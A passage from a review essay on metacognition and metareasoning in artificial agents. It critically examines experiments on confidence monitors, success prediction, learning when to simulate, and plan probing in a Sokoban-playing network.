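The monitor alone rarely helped. Its best result was in Asterix, where Vargas Mazuera counts a t-score of 2.22 as statistically significant. However, the usual two-sided threshold is 2.78 with three runs of each version. The strongest evidence for the full system comes from Seaquest, in which the player has to manage oxygen, avoid enemies and rescue divers. Neither component helped by itself in that game, but together they more than doubled the reward.

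Vargas Mazuera concludes from t-scores that the full system beat the actor-critic agent in every MinAtar game, but t-scores depend on how much the runs varied as well as on how well the agents played. The actor-critic agent earned more reward in Breakout and over twice as much in Space Invaders. It also earned more in three of the four multi-agent environments, although its results there varied widely.

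In the equations for the single-agent games, the cascade's first repetition already gives the hidden layer its full value. Each of the other 49 repetitions mixes 2% of that value with 98% of the same value, so they should have no effect unless something else in the network varies between them. The program may differ from the equations, or the cascade's apparent benefit may be partly chance, which is a serious possibility with three runs. Training with the cascade took almost ten times as long as training without it.

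In another experiment, agents learned four games in sequence, using a frozen copy of the earlier network to limit forgetting. In preliminary tests with a monitor, they kept an average of 45% of their earlier performance after one new game, with a standard deviation of 31 points. Most of the benefit was gone after two or more new games.

The bet does not influence the choice of action in any of these agents, so an agent could place a low bet on every move of a game and still play the same way. Bets can change later behaviour only because training on them adjusts weights that the monitor and the policy share.

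### Removing the self-model

Because a monitor is a separate part of the system, an experimenter can remove it and see what changes. Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, tried this on 20 agents in a small grid world. Each agent saw one of two cues, partly obscured by noise, and went to one of two zones to report which cue it had seen. On half the trials, it then gave a confidence between 0 and 1. A confidence above 0.5 counted as a bet, and the agent gained a point if its report was correct and lost one if it was wrong. With a lower confidence, its score didn't change.

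The agent stored the cue in a workspace, a four-slot memory that its policy used to choose actions. A separate self-model received 89 numbers: the state of the agent's recurrent memory, a summary of the workspace, the scores for its seven possible actions and two measures of uncertainty. The confidence output took its input only from the self-model. During training, Phua labelled each report the agent was about to make as right or wrong, and the confidence output learned to predict the label.

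Phua then replaced the self-model's output with zeros, without retraining. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 88.5% to 88.2%. The type-2 AUROC fell from 0.92 to exactly 0.50 in every agent, and confidence stayed near 0.54 on every trial. Phua compares this to blindsight and regards it as support for higher-order theories of consciousness, but stresses that the agents aren't conscious.

Most of this result follows from how the components were connected. The policy received no input from the self-model, so removing the self-model could not directly affect the choice of zone. The confidence output received input only from the self-model, so after the removal it got the same zeros on every trial and could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC therefore had to fall to 0.50, whatever the self-model had learned.

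The AUROC of 0.92 before the removal shows that the agent's internal state contained enough information to predict most of its errors, and that a small module could learn to extract it. When Phua instead replaced the self-model's output with noise or shuffled it, the AUROC again fell to about 0.50. The confidence output therefore depended on the information in the self-model's output on each trial, not merely on receiving some activity.

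None of this shows that accurate confidence requires a self-model. An experimenter could test that by training another agent whose confidence output reads the workspace directly. Phua made a related comparison using principal component analysis, a standard method that compresses data by keeping the directions in which the data vary most. The compressed data predicted correctness with an AUROC only about five points lower than the self-model's. In one agent whose confidence predicted correctness no better than chance, a simple readout from the workspace did better than the self-model.

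Phua calls the main result a double dissociation, but that would also require a second kind of damage that impaired accuracy and spared confidence. In a further test, Phua emptied the workspace and left the self-model in place, and the AUROC fell to 0.49. An agent with an empty workspace has probably lost the cue and has to guess, and no monitor can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so the fall may not mean that the self-model had nothing left to monitor.

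With its confidence stuck at 0.54, the agent would bet on every trial. We calculate that at 88.2% accuracy it would earn an average of 0.76 points per trial, compared with 0.88 if it declined every trial it would have got wrong. The task therefore offered only a small reward for good monitoring, but the confidence output didn't have to learn from reward. Phua acknowledges that it is an open question whether an agent could learn calibrated confidence from reward alone, without labels.

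### Monitoring modules that the agent ignored

Xie (2026), in *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, gave agents monitoring modules without labelling their decisions right or wrong. The agents lived on a circular track with five pieces of food and two predators. Food earned 1 point, and being caught cost 5. Xie measured success by the number of pieces of food eaten per death.

Each agent processed what it observed in three layers that changed at different speeds, and three modules monitored these layers. A metacognition module produced confidence, uncertainty, and a division of attention between the layers. It also measured surprise as its error in predicting the layers' next state. A self-model predicted the layers' state five steps ahead. The third module estimated how much was happening and adjusted how heavily the agent discounted future rewards.

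In the add-on design, the agent received the modules' outputs as extra inputs, which it could learn to use or ignore. The modules provided no significant benefit in 20 runs of each version. After 10,000 steps in the standard environment, agents with the modules ate 0.75 pieces of food per death and agents without them ate 0.74. The modules also gave no benefit in a two-dimensional version of the environment, but this was a weak test because agents barely learned to survive there.

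Xie found that the modules' outputs had become nearly constant. In one typical run, confidence averaged 0.47 with a standard deviation of 0.002 over 10,000 steps. The division of attention didn't change even around the agent's deaths, and the discount factor moved only between 0.99009 and 0.99027. Xie attributes this to the modules repackaging information the agent already had, which gave the agent no reason to use them.

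The training objective may be another reason for the flat confidence. The metacognition module learned to predict the agent's next internal state, but its training never compared confidence with success or failure, so nothing trained the confidence output to track the agent's chances of survival. Phua's agents did receive this kind of feedback, because every report came with a label.

A constant confidence signal could not guide the agent, but the agent might have responded to one that varied. To test this, Xie recorded the probabilities of the agent's actions at regular intervals, each time changing one module's output by 0.5 and measuring how far the probabilities shifted.

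Xie measured the shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each action, it takes the natural logarithm of the old probability divided by the new one, multiplies this by the old probability, and adds up the results. If the probabilities of moving left, staying and moving right go from 50%, 30% and 20% to 40%, 40% and 20%, the divergence is 0.025. When Xie changed confidence by around 200 times its normal variation, the average divergence was below 0.00001. For two equally likely actions, that corresponds to a shift from 50% to about 50.2%, so the agent would have ignored the signal even if it had been informative.

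This comes close to the control test, because the experimenter sets the signal and keeps the rest of the agent's state the same. But Xie recalculated only the last stage of the network, so the test could miss an effect that builds up over several steps. The divergence also has no direction, so a large value would show that confidence affects the agent, but not that low confidence makes it more careful.

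**Moving the modules onto the decision pathway.** Xie then redesigned the agent so that it had to use the modules. Low confidence increased the reward for exploring during training. Surprise triggered an exchange of information between the layers, which had previously happened every ten steps. The self-model's prediction went directly into the policy. Xie compared the designs in a harder environment, where predators alternated between fast and slow phases, 30% of the food was poisonous and the agent's observations were noisy. These are the results after 50,000 steps:

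| Version | Food per death, mean ± standard deviation |
| --- | --- |
| Modules as add-ons | 0.90 ± 0.20 |
| Add-ons trained on random targets | 0.98 ± 0.30 |
| No monitoring | 1.03 ± 0.32 |
| Modules on the decision pathway | 1.08 ± 0.35 |
| Larger network, no monitoring | 1.18 ± 0.40 |

The new design beat the add-ons in 13 of 20 runs, by an average of 0.62 standard deviations (Cohen's d), just short of significance (p = 0.06). It beat the agent without monitoring in 11 of 20 runs, and that difference was small and not significant (d = 0.15, p = 0.67). Xie concludes that the redesign probably repaired mild harm from modules that competed with the task during training. That harm is uncertain, since the add-ons weren't significantly worse than no monitoring (p = 0.14).

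The result doesn't rule out a useful effect. If we treat the runs as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the new design's advantage over no monitoring is about −0.16 to 0.26 pieces of food per death. The upper end would be an improvement of a quarter. But any gain might come from the size of the network, because the redesign doubled the number of inputs to the policy, and a larger network with no modules scored higher than the redesigned one. As a control, Xie suggests giving the policy the same number of random inputs. After 10,000 steps in the same environment, the redesigned agents scored 0.84, compared with 0.90 for those without monitoring.

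Xie also tested each connection separately. Agents scored 1.04 with only the self-model connected, 0.96 with only confidence and 0.94 with only surprise. Most of the improvement over the add-ons therefore came from a module that predicts the agent's future internal state rather than evaluating its decisions. Confidence affected only how much the agent explored during training, much like the meta-trust in Zhang and colleagues' system, so putting it on the "decision pathway" in this way doesn't let the agent hesitate when its confidence drops.

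### Predicting success and acting on it

Valiente and Pilly (2024), in *Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)*, built an agent in which predicted success affects the next action. They made two versions. One relies on language models and works in a text-based game. Everything below concerns the other, which controls a simulated robot arm.

Valiente and Pilly extended Dreamer-v3, a reinforcement-learning agent that learns a world model, which is a network that predicts what will happen after each action. They added an output that predicts whether the agent will complete its task, and how soon. It gives five probabilities, one for each fifth of the time limit. Five ones mean success in the first fifth, and five zeros mean failure. Like Phua's, this output learns from labels, because the simulator reports when a task is complete.

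The agent uses the prediction to choose its actions. At each moment, it simulates ten steps in its world model. After each simulated step, it calculates how a small change to the model's internal state would affect the sum of the five probabilities, and moves the state slightly in the direction that raises the sum. It then takes the action that its policy recommends for the adjusted state.

The method adjusts the policy's internal state rather than searching directly for better actions. Suppose the policy can pull a handle once the gripper is beside it, but the gripper is some distance away. An adjustment might make the internal state resemble one in which the gripper is closer, and the policy would then act as if it were. This could move the arm usefully towards the handle, or it could close the gripper on empty air. The result depends on whether the states that the model rates as successful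 also lead to actions that work in the real situation.

Valiente and Pilly trained the agent on ten tasks, such as opening a door and pushing an object, and then gave it ten new ones, with 20 attempts at each. It completed seven of the new tasks, while Dreamer-v3 completed none. Its success predictions were 92% accurate with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 39% and 0.63 for Dreamer-v3. Dreamer-v3 doesn't predict success directly, so Valiente and Pilly used its value estimates and counted those above the median as predictions of success.

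Solving seven new tasks is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that judging competence caused it. Valiente and Pilly don't compare their agent with one that adjusts its internal state in the same way to raise its ordinary value estimate. If that agent also solved seven tasks, the adjustments themselves would explain the improvement. They also don't say how many training runs produced these results.

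The prediction scores are difficult to compare. An AUROC requires both successes and failures, but Dreamer-v3 never succeeded on the new tasks. If every outcome had been a failure, a threshold at the median would have given an accuracy of 50%, not 39%. The comparison must therefore have included some successes, but their source is unclear. The scores also pool every moment of every task, so an agent could do well by learning which tasks it usually completes, like the stimulus learner that declines everything difficult, or by noticing that it has almost finished pressing down a handle.

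This is also not a strict transfer test, because the agent kept learning during its 20 attempts and the simulator kept reporting whether it succeeded. A stricter test would freeze the success predictor after the original ten tasks and check whether it could predict the outcome of the agent's first attempts at the new tasks.

### Is a monitor only another classifier?

A sceptic can object that the monitors in all these designs are ordinary classifiers whose object happens to be a network. A classifier that takes in pixels and outputs "cat" is a first-order system. If an engineer replaces the pixels with another network's activations and "cat" with "error", the classifier still works the same way, using links between numbers and labels that it learned in training. The engineer could even connect the monitor to a network in another building, and nobody would say that either network was thinking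 about its own thinking.

The objection is stronger because activations also carry information about the outside world. A monitor might learn that the activations produced by blurred pictures tend to precede errors. It would then be detecting blur, much as a person can read a thermometer to learn about the weather without learning about the thermometer. So a monitor can read a network's internal state and still fail the internal-source test.

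The best reply is that a monitor is a classifier but can still be metacognitive, depending on how it is related to the rest of the system. The brain cells that monitor a decision needn't differ in kind from those that make it. In *Learning to be conscious*, Cleeremans, Achoui and colleagues propose that the brain learns to redescribe its own activity to itself, and so develops metarepresentations that qualify its first-order representations. A first-order state might represent a cat on the left, and a metarepresentation might mark that state as unreliable. Nelson and Narens likewise define the meta-level by its relation to the object-level.

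An experimenter can check this relation with the internal-source and control tests. The monitor in another building could pass the internal-source test but would fail the control test, because the network it judges never receives the judgement. The monitors in the Montréal game agents have a similar shortcoming. They resemble Nelson and Narens's limiting case, in which a mechanism monitors a process without controlling it.

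The reply works for accounts that define metacognition by monitoring and control, but it doesn't satisfy Carruthers's demand for a representation of a mental state as such. A monitor trained on a single network never has to distinguish "this network is wrong" from "I am wrong". An experimenter could make the distinction necessary by giving one monitor the activations of two networks, only one of which controls the agent's actions. The agent would have to stop and check when its own network was likely to be wrong, and carry on when the error was in the other.

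## Agents that choose when and what to compute

Stopping to check an answer takes time that an agent could spend acting. Metareasoning is the problem of deciding which computations to perform and when to stop, by weighing their benefit against the time and other resources they use. An agent that solves this problem controls its own processing but may not monitor it, because it could decide when to think using only features of the task.

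### Thinking as a decision problem

In 1968, the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a chess program should choose which moves to examine by how much examining each one was likely to improve its decision. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea in the late 1980s and used it to guide a program that played Othello.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, state the problem as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a sequence of choices. In an ordinary decision process the states are situations in the world, such as positions on a board. Here a state is what the agent has learned from its computations so far, which fixes its beliefs. The agent can perform another computation, at a cost of c, or it can stop. Each computation changes its beliefs in a way it can't predict exactly. When it stops, it takes the option that now looks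 best and receives that option's expected value. The aim is to maximise the average of

value of the chosen option − c × number of computations.

*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives. She can simulate the damage to each city, but the simulations are noisy and she has time for only a few. The value of a simulation is the improvement she can expect in her final decision if she runs it and continues as well as possible, minus a penalty for every simulation she runs. She should stop when no simulation has a positive value.

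### When another simulation is worth its cost

Suppose a delivery robot can take route A, which has a known success rate, or route B, which is new. It can simulate trips along B, and simulated trips succeed as often as real ones would. A delivery earns 1 point and each simulation subtracts 0.01. If every success rate for B is equally likely at the start, the robot's estimate of B's success rate after s successes in n simulations is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

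Before any simulation, the estimate for B is 0.5. One success would raise it to 0.667 and one failure would lower it to 0.333, with equal probability. If A's success rate is also 0.5, the robot would choose B after a success and gain 0.167, or choose A after a failure and lose nothing. The average gain is 0.083, about eight times the penalty for running the simulation.

| Simulations of B so far | Estimate for B | Success rate of A | Estimate for B after another success | Average gain from one more simulation |
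| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.083 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.667 | 0.033 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.667 | 0 |
| 98 (49 successes) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.002 |
| 98 (49 successes) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.505 | 0 |

A simulation has value only if its result could change the robot's choice. When route A succeeds 90% of the time, one simulation of route B can't change that choice. When the robot has already simulated B 98 times, another result barely moves the estimate, so it isn't worth the computation even if the routes look equally good. The less the robot knows about the routes, the further apart they can be while simulation is still worthwhile. A gap of 0.1 between their estimated success rates matters little before the first simulation, but after 98 it is enough for the robot to stop simulating.

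An agent that looks only one simulation ahead can stop too early. Suppose A succeeds 70% of the time and the robot knows nothing about B. One success would raise B's estimated success rate to 0.667, which is still below A's, so one simulation seems worthless. But two successes in a row, which have a probability of one third, would raise the estimate to 0.75, so the average gain is 0.017. The robot would run the second simulation only if the first succeeded, so the average penalty for simulating is 0.015. This is less than the gain, so the robot should start simulating.

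Hay and colleagues proved that in problems of this form an ideal agent never performs more than r(1 − r)/c − 3 computations, where r is the success rate of the known option and c is the utility lost with each computation. If r is 0.5 and c is 0.01, the limit is 22. Other problems have no such limit. Suppose the robot knows that A succeeds half the time and that B succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time. Each simulated success of B doubles the odds that B is the better route, and each failure halves them. After one success and one failure the odds are back at their starting value, so if simulating was worthwhile at the start, it is worthwhile again. The robot could continue indefinitely and lose more utility than the decision is worth, though long runs are very unlikely.

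### The cost of deciding what to compute

Finding the best sequence of computations is itself a large computation. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) describes a regress, in which an agent can reason optimally at one level only by doing a great deal of computation one level higher, where it would need another reasoner to reduce that computation. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) proves that metareasoning is only polynomially harder than the underlying planning problem, so the extra work doesn't grow explosively with the size of the problem. This makes the regress look less serious, but the paper still concludes that optimal metareasoning is impractical. An agent needs metareasoning because it lacks the resources to solve the planning problem in full, so it can't solve a harder problem either.

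Callaway and colleagues therefore had a program learn an approximation. The program estimates the value of a computation from the benefit of performing it and then stopping, the benefit of learning everything relevant, and the penalty for computing. Training adjusts the weight of each. In one test, the program had to predict which of two outcomes would occur, gaining a point if right and losing one if wrong. It could first make up to 29 observations, each of which lowered its score. It came within about 5% of the best possible score at every penalty tested, and scored 20% higher on average than a rule that looked one step ahead. Callaway and colleagues chose the quantities that the program weighed, but recent agents have had to find their own.

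### An agent that can move or imagine moving

*A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) trained a 100-unit recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next, to find its way through small mazes. Each maze was a grid of 16 squares with walls and a hidden goal. Each time the agent reached the goal, it earned a reward and reappeared at a random square, while the goal stayed in place. An episode lasted 20 seconds of simulated time.

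At each step the agent could move, which took 400 milliseconds, or simulate, which took 120. In a simulation, the network chose imagined moves from its own policy, and a learned world model predicted where each would lead, for eight moves or until the agent reached the imagined goal. The network then received the imagined moves as input, along with whether they had reached the goal. Jensen and colleagues built in the option to simulate, whereas a Sokoban-playing agent developed a delay without such an option. Their agent learned when to simulate from reward over 8 million episodes, after which they froze its weights.

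A simulation takes 0.3 times as long as a move, so it is worthwhile if it shortens the route by more than 0.3 moves on average. The world model contains only what the agent has already learned about the maze, so simulating gives the agent no new facts. It can still help because the network doesn't always find the best route from those facts in a single step.

Five trained agents simulated on about 30% of their steps, or by our calculation about 11% of their time. They simulated more when the goal was far away and at the start of each attempt to reach it. Jensen and colleagues also gave the task to people online and estimated how long each of 94 participants thought before each move, after subtracting the time needed to see the maze and press a key. People thought longer in the same situations.

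The agents' tendency to simulate matches people's thinking times only weakly. When Jensen and colleagues made the agents follow each person's path, the probability of simulating had a correlation of 0.19 with that person's thinking time. The number of squares to the goal had a correlation of 0.27, so it predicted thinking time better than the agents did. After they removed the effect of distance, the agents' correlation fell to 0.07, still above chance. Thinking times for single moves are noisy, so even a very good model might not score highly. But much of the match seems to arise because people and agents both tend to think more when the goal is farther away.

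There is better evidence that the simulations help the agent. Jensen and colleagues made agents run a fixed number of simulations just after finding the goal, then prevented further ones. The more simulations the agents ran, up to at least 15, the fewer moves they needed to return to the goal. The improvement was much smaller when the network ran for the same number of steps but received no simulation results, so the content of the simulations mattered. Agents also earned less reward when they couldn't simulate, and when they ran the usual number of simulations at random moments. The last result shows that the agents had learned when to simulate as well as how much.

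### An agent that chooses what to think about

Jensen's agent can decide to think but can't choose what to think about. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, an April 2026 preprint by Chen, Callaway and colleagues, describes a recurrent network with several mental actions. Each action sends a query to a separate module, which might represent a memory or a world model, and the module returns a piece of information. Each query incurs a small penalty and doesn't change the outside world. The network learns from reward which queries to make and when to act.

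The simplest version copies experiments in which people chose between two or three snacks while a camera tracked their eyes. Each snack has a true value that the agent can't observe directly. Looking at a snack returns that value plus random noise with a standard deviation of 7, which is larger than the typical difference between snacks. The agent loses 0.005 points for another look at the same snack and 0.12 points for switching to a different one. The agent, which has 48 units, can look or choose at every step, for up to 100 steps.

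As in the robot example, looking at an item is most useful when its value is uncertain or close to that of the item that currently seems best. The agent learned to favor both kinds of item. When it switched, it usually moved to an item it had looked at less than the others, but this is partly automatic because the first switch always goes to an item it hasn't looked at yet. Its focus on the best items is better evidence of learning. With three snacks, the agent at first looked at the worst one about as often as chance would predict, then increasingly ignored it and compared the best two. People did the same.

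Chen and colleagues then searched the network's internal state for the beliefs that an ideal reasoner would use. For each snack, these are an estimated value and a precision, which is 1 divided by the remaining variance. Simple linear readouts recovered both almost perfectly, along with which snack the agent was looking at. With two snacks, the estimated values lay along two separate directions in the internal state. Like an ideal reasoner's estimates, the state was nearly the same whether the agent looked left and then right or right and then left, and it changed less with each further look.

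The decoded precision is a simpler quantity than it appears. In this task, the values start with a standard deviation of 4.33, so after n looks the precision is

1/4.33² + n/7².

The uncertainty falls from 4.33 to about 2.5 after five looks and 2.0 after ten, whatever the agent saw. Counting the looks at each snack would therefore give a network all the information required for the readout. A count is still useful for deciding where to look next, but Chen and colleagues did not alter the precision signal to see whether the agent would look elsewhere.

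In a harder task, the agent planned a path through a branching tree of 11 states, each adding or subtracting up to 8 points. Each query deducted 0.24 points and revealed a state's reward and connections. Like people in an eye-tracking experiment, the agent tended to extend the paths that had earned the most so far. It also queried some states more than once, which a planner with perfect memory would have no reason to do. When Chen and colleagues added noise to the agent's internal state, its repeat queries favoured good states more strongly.

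The repeat queries suggest that the agent compensates for forgetting, but the preprint's main text doesn't state whether the agent trained with the noise. If it did, it could have learned a fixed habit of checking good states again. If the noise was new, the change must come from how the trained network responds to a damaged memory. Even then, the agent might simply look again wherever a value is missing, much as Carruthers's monkey declines a memory test when it has no image of the picture.

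### Search and stopping in other systems

Game programs choose their computations too. The Go program KataGo has a neural network that computes a policy and a value estimate for each position. Before it plays, it explores possible continuations one at a time. At each position in the search it follows the move with the highest total of

estimated value + k × policy probability × √(all visits) / (1 + visits to this move),

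where k is a constant that sets how much the program explores. Suppose k is 1 and the program has made 100 visits. One move has a value of 0.50, a policy probability of 0.4 and 79 visits, for a total of 0.55. Another has a value of 0.45, a probability of 0.3 and 19 visits, for a total of 0.60. The program explores the second move although it looks worse, because it has examined it less. The number of visits serves as a rough measure of ignorance, similar to the robot's n.

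Hay and colleagues object to an older formula of this kind because it came from the theory of gambling machines. A gambler loses money by playing a bad machine, but simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. A program that only simulates should therefore examine poor-looking moves more often. Gambling theory also lacks a rule for when to stop simulating and act. Their own rules, based on the value of information, did better than the older formula in simple choice problems and in Go.

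A game-playing program could save a lot of computation by learning to predict when further search is unlikely to change its move, and then playing at once. In tests on full-size Go and a related game, two minutes of search left the network's first choice unchanged in more than half of positions. *Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training* applies a similar idea to learning. AlphaZero learns board games by playing against itself, and the paper's method creates extra practice games from positions where uncertainty is high.

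Some networks learn when to stop computing. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which Guan Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a small network that solves puzzles such as Sudoku and revises its whole answer for up to 16 rounds. After each round, an extra output estimates the value of stopping. Its training target is 1 if the current answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, so it in effect measures confidence. The network could use this output to spend more rounds on puzzles it hasn't yet solved.

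Later work suggests that the stopping rule matters less than this design implies. ARC Prize, which runs a set of puzzle tests for AI, found in August 2025 that much of the model's performance came from revising its answers repeatedly, especially when it also did so during training. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau pointed out that the model uses its stopping rule only in training, to move on sooner from puzzles it has solved. When tested, it runs all 16 rounds on every puzzle, even the easy ones. Her smaller model kept the prediction of correctness but dropped a second output that estimated the value of continuing. Its accuracy on hard Sudoku puzzles was 87.4%, compared with 86.1% when it kept that output.

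### Is the signal about the agent or the maze?

Jensen's agent controls its own computation, since it decides when to simulate and its score falls when it can't. But Jensen and colleagues changed the simulations in their experiments, whereas the control test requires changing whatever signal makes the agent start one. That signal could be a fact about the maze. The agent knows its position and the walls, and it predicts where the goal is, so a rule such as "simulate when the goal is more than three squares away" would produce much of the pattern.

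Jensen and colleagues compared simulations that reached the goal with ones that failed, starting from the same maze, square and internal state. The agent was less likely to simulate again after a success. The maze was identical in both cases, so the decision must depend on what happened in the simulation and not on the maze alone. This is evidence that the agent would pass the internal-source test, although a sceptic can still describe the difference as a belief about the route, since a successful simulation gives the agent better reason to think that the route leads to the goal.

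Metareasoning raises some doubt about Carruthers's explanation of the opt-out test, which relies only on the strength of a belief. The robot estimates route B's chance of success at 0.5 both before the first simulation and after the 98th, but simulating is worthwhile only in the first case. The strength of its belief can't explain this difference, so the robot also needs some measure of how easily further evidence would change that belief.

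A defender of Carruthers can reply that the robot has a richer belief about the route. At first it considers every success rate equally likely, and later it considers only rates near 0.5 plausible. Both beliefs are about B. The formal theory doesn't settle the matter, because under it the agent's choices depend on its beliefs, but the agent doesn't have to represent them as beliefs. The count of looks in Chen's agent is ambiguous in the same way. It records the agent's own activity, which the snacks don't determine, but it also measures how much evidence the agent has about each snack.

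Jensen and colleagues report two further results that look like self-knowledge. Smaller networks often simulated more than larger ones, and networks of every size simulated more early in training, when they were worse at the task. Both results could arise without self-knowledge, because each network learned its own policy from its own rewards. Training could make a small network simulate often without the network representing that it is small, and could make it simulate less as the choices it made without simulating improved.

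To decide between these explanations, an experimenter would have to impair a single trained agent. She would freeze its weights, keep the mazes the same, and damage either its ability to choose moves or the world model that it uses in simulations. The explanations predict different results:

| Damage | If the signal is about the maze | If the signal is about the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worse immediate choice of moves | No change | More simulation |
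| Worse world model | No change | Less simulation |

The second kind of damage helps distinguish an agent that tracks its own abilities from one that simulates more after any disturbance. An agent that tracks its abilities should rely less on simulations when they become misleading.

Noise in the network could damage its representation of the maze, so the experimenter should check that a readout can still recover the walls and the distance to the goal. Noise could also make the scores for the four moves more equal, which would automatically raise the probability of simulating, as it did for declining in the opt-out test. She should check whether the score for simulating has itself risen. Jensen's agent also resets its internal state at the start of every episode, so within 20 seconds it would lose anything it had learned about its own damage.

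Training also gave the agent no reason to track its own reliability, since its abilities never changed suddenly. A fairer test would train an agent with a world model that is accurate in some episodes and poor in others, and let it carry information between episodes. The experimenter would then damage the agent's ability to choose moves, which had always worked in training. If the agent then simulated more in a new kind of maze, a learned response to bad simulations couldn't explain the increase.

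### Mental effort

These agents could also be metacognitive in the way Carruthers and Williams describe for mental effort, if a signal of their own workload guided their thinking. An agent that uses metareasoning weighs the benefit of thinking against the time and computation it takes, so it might seem to appraise its own effort.

In these experiments, the time or penalty for a given computation is the same whether the agent has just performed ten others or none. A simulation always takes Jensen's agent 120 milliseconds, and the agent receives the elapsed time as an input. Chen's agent receives each penalty as part of its last reward. Jensen and colleagues also tried a version in which longer simulations took more time, but that time still depended only on the number of imagined moves. Training can build fixed times and penalties like these into a policy, so neither agent needs a signal of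 how hard it is currently working.

An agent could use a signal of its own workload if its simulations shared a limited memory with a second task. An experimenter could vary how much the second task stored while keeping the maze and the time each simulation takes the same. If the agent simulated less under a heavy load, that would suggest it uses such a signal, but it might simulate less only because its simulations had become worse. The experimenter would then look for activations that rise with the load, whatever the second task is, and raise them artificially while the memory is almost empty, so that simulations still work as well as before and take no longer. If the agent still simulated less, a signal of its own workload would be controlling its thinking, as Carruthers and Williams's account requires.

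## A Sokoban player that delays in order to plan

Jensen's and Chen's agents could stop to think because their designers gave them actions for doing so. An agent trained to play the puzzle game Sokoban could only move up, down, left or right, and every step lowered its score, but it still learned to walk in circles before pushing any boxes. Researchers have also found its plan inside the network, so they can see what happens to the plan while the agent delays.

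### A game of irreversible pushes

A Sokoban player walks around a small warehouse, pushing boxes onto marked target squares. The levels in these experiments have four boxes and four targets on an 8×8 board surrounded by walls. The player can push a box but can't pull it, so a single push can make a level unsolvable. A box in a corner can never move again, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. The level is then lost unless that corner is a target. Some mistakes are harder to foresee, as when a box on its way to one target blocks the only route to another.

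In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network of 1.29 million parameters on this game, following a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The network is recurrent, like Jensen's, and runs its three layers three times before each move. Each layer is laid out like the board, with a set of activations for every square. The network gained 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for completing the level, and lost 0.1 for every step. It learned from these rewards over 2 billion steps, without a model of the game or a program for searching ahead.

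The trained agent solved an extra 4.7% of levels when the researchers made it stand still for six steps at the start. In one of these levels, without the delay, it had pushed the boxes in the wrong order and blocked one of them. Across the levels it solved only with the delay, it placed its first three boxes later than it had without the delay and its last box sooner, so the extra time seems to have made it less greedy.

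Delay can therefore be worth its penalty. A player that walks in a four-step circle loses 0.4 points. If we count only the 10-point bonus for completing the level, the circle is worthwhile when it raises the chance of completion by more than 4 percentage points. The true threshold is higher because training also gives later rewards less weight. A perfect player would gain nothing by waiting, and *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) proves in a formal model that an optimal policy never takes an action that only changes its own internal state.

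### Reading and changing the plan

To find a plan in the network, researchers use linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activations. Taufeeque and colleagues trained one to predict, from the activations for a single square, which way the agent would next push a box from that square, if at all. Together, the predictions for every square make a map of arrows, which often form a path from a box to a target.

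They score the probe with F1, which combines the share of predicted pushes that happen with the share of actual pushes that the probe predicts. If these are 80% and 60%, F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.6 / (0.8 + 0.6), or 69%. The best box probe scored 86%. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports similar arrows in another network of the same design. Probes that read the board directly did far worse, so the information came from the network's processing rather than the probe's.

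To test whether the network uses this plan, both groups edited it. Taufeeque and colleagues made the smallest change to the activations that would bring the probe's reading up to a chosen level. If *h* is the list of activations, *p* the list of probe weights and α the chosen level, they add

*p* × (α − *h·p*) / |*p*|²

whenever the reading, *h·p*, is below α. For example, if *h* is (1, 0), *p* is (1, 2) and α is 6, the reading is 1 and |*p*|² is 5. The change is therefore 1 × *p*, which gives (2, 2) and a reading of 6.

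With such edits, the agent pushed a box in the chosen direction 44% of the time. It tended not to follow edits that would have made the level obviously unsolvable. The success rate was 78% when the researchers counted an edit as successful if the agent followed any one of the three alternative directions.

Bush and colleagues tested whether an edit could change a whole route. They built levels with a short route and a long one. Their edit marked squares on the short route as ones the agent would never use and added an arrow at the start of the long route. When they edited the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 99% of cases and pushed a box the long way in 81%. Edits of similar size from untrained probes succeeded in 28% and 4% of cases, respectively. The arrows therefore count as a plan here, because they help determine what the agent does.

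### Walking in circles

Taufeeque and colleagues counted a circle whenever the agent returned to an earlier position without touching a box. They found 13,702 on medium-difficulty levels, after merging overlapping ones, and most began in the first five steps. The plan read by the box probe was 51% accurate at the start of a circle, compared with 68% at matching times in levels where the agent wasn't circling. The agent therefore tends to circle when its plan is poor, or at least differs from what it will eventually do, since the probe's accuracy is measured against the agent's own later moves.

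The plan also improved faster during circles, by 0.96 percentage points per step compared with 0.60 elsewhere. (An appendix to the paper gives 1.40 and 0.84, a similar ratio.) But the plan was less accurate during circles, at 51% compared with 68% elsewhere, so it had more room to improve. By our calculation, each step closed about 2% of the remaining gap in both cases, so the faster improvement doesn't show that the agent thinks more effectively while circling. Circling may help only because the agent keeps computing without committing to a push.

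The agent circles less when it is given time to think in another way, which is better evidence that circles provide time. Forcing it to think for six steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early circles. In a more precise test, the researchers made the agent stand still just before each circle, for as many steps as the circle would have taken. In 82% of cases, it then didn't circle for the same number of steps again. In at least 60%, it went through the same positions over the next 30 steps as it had after circling. This indicates that the agent mostly needed the extra time rather than the walking.

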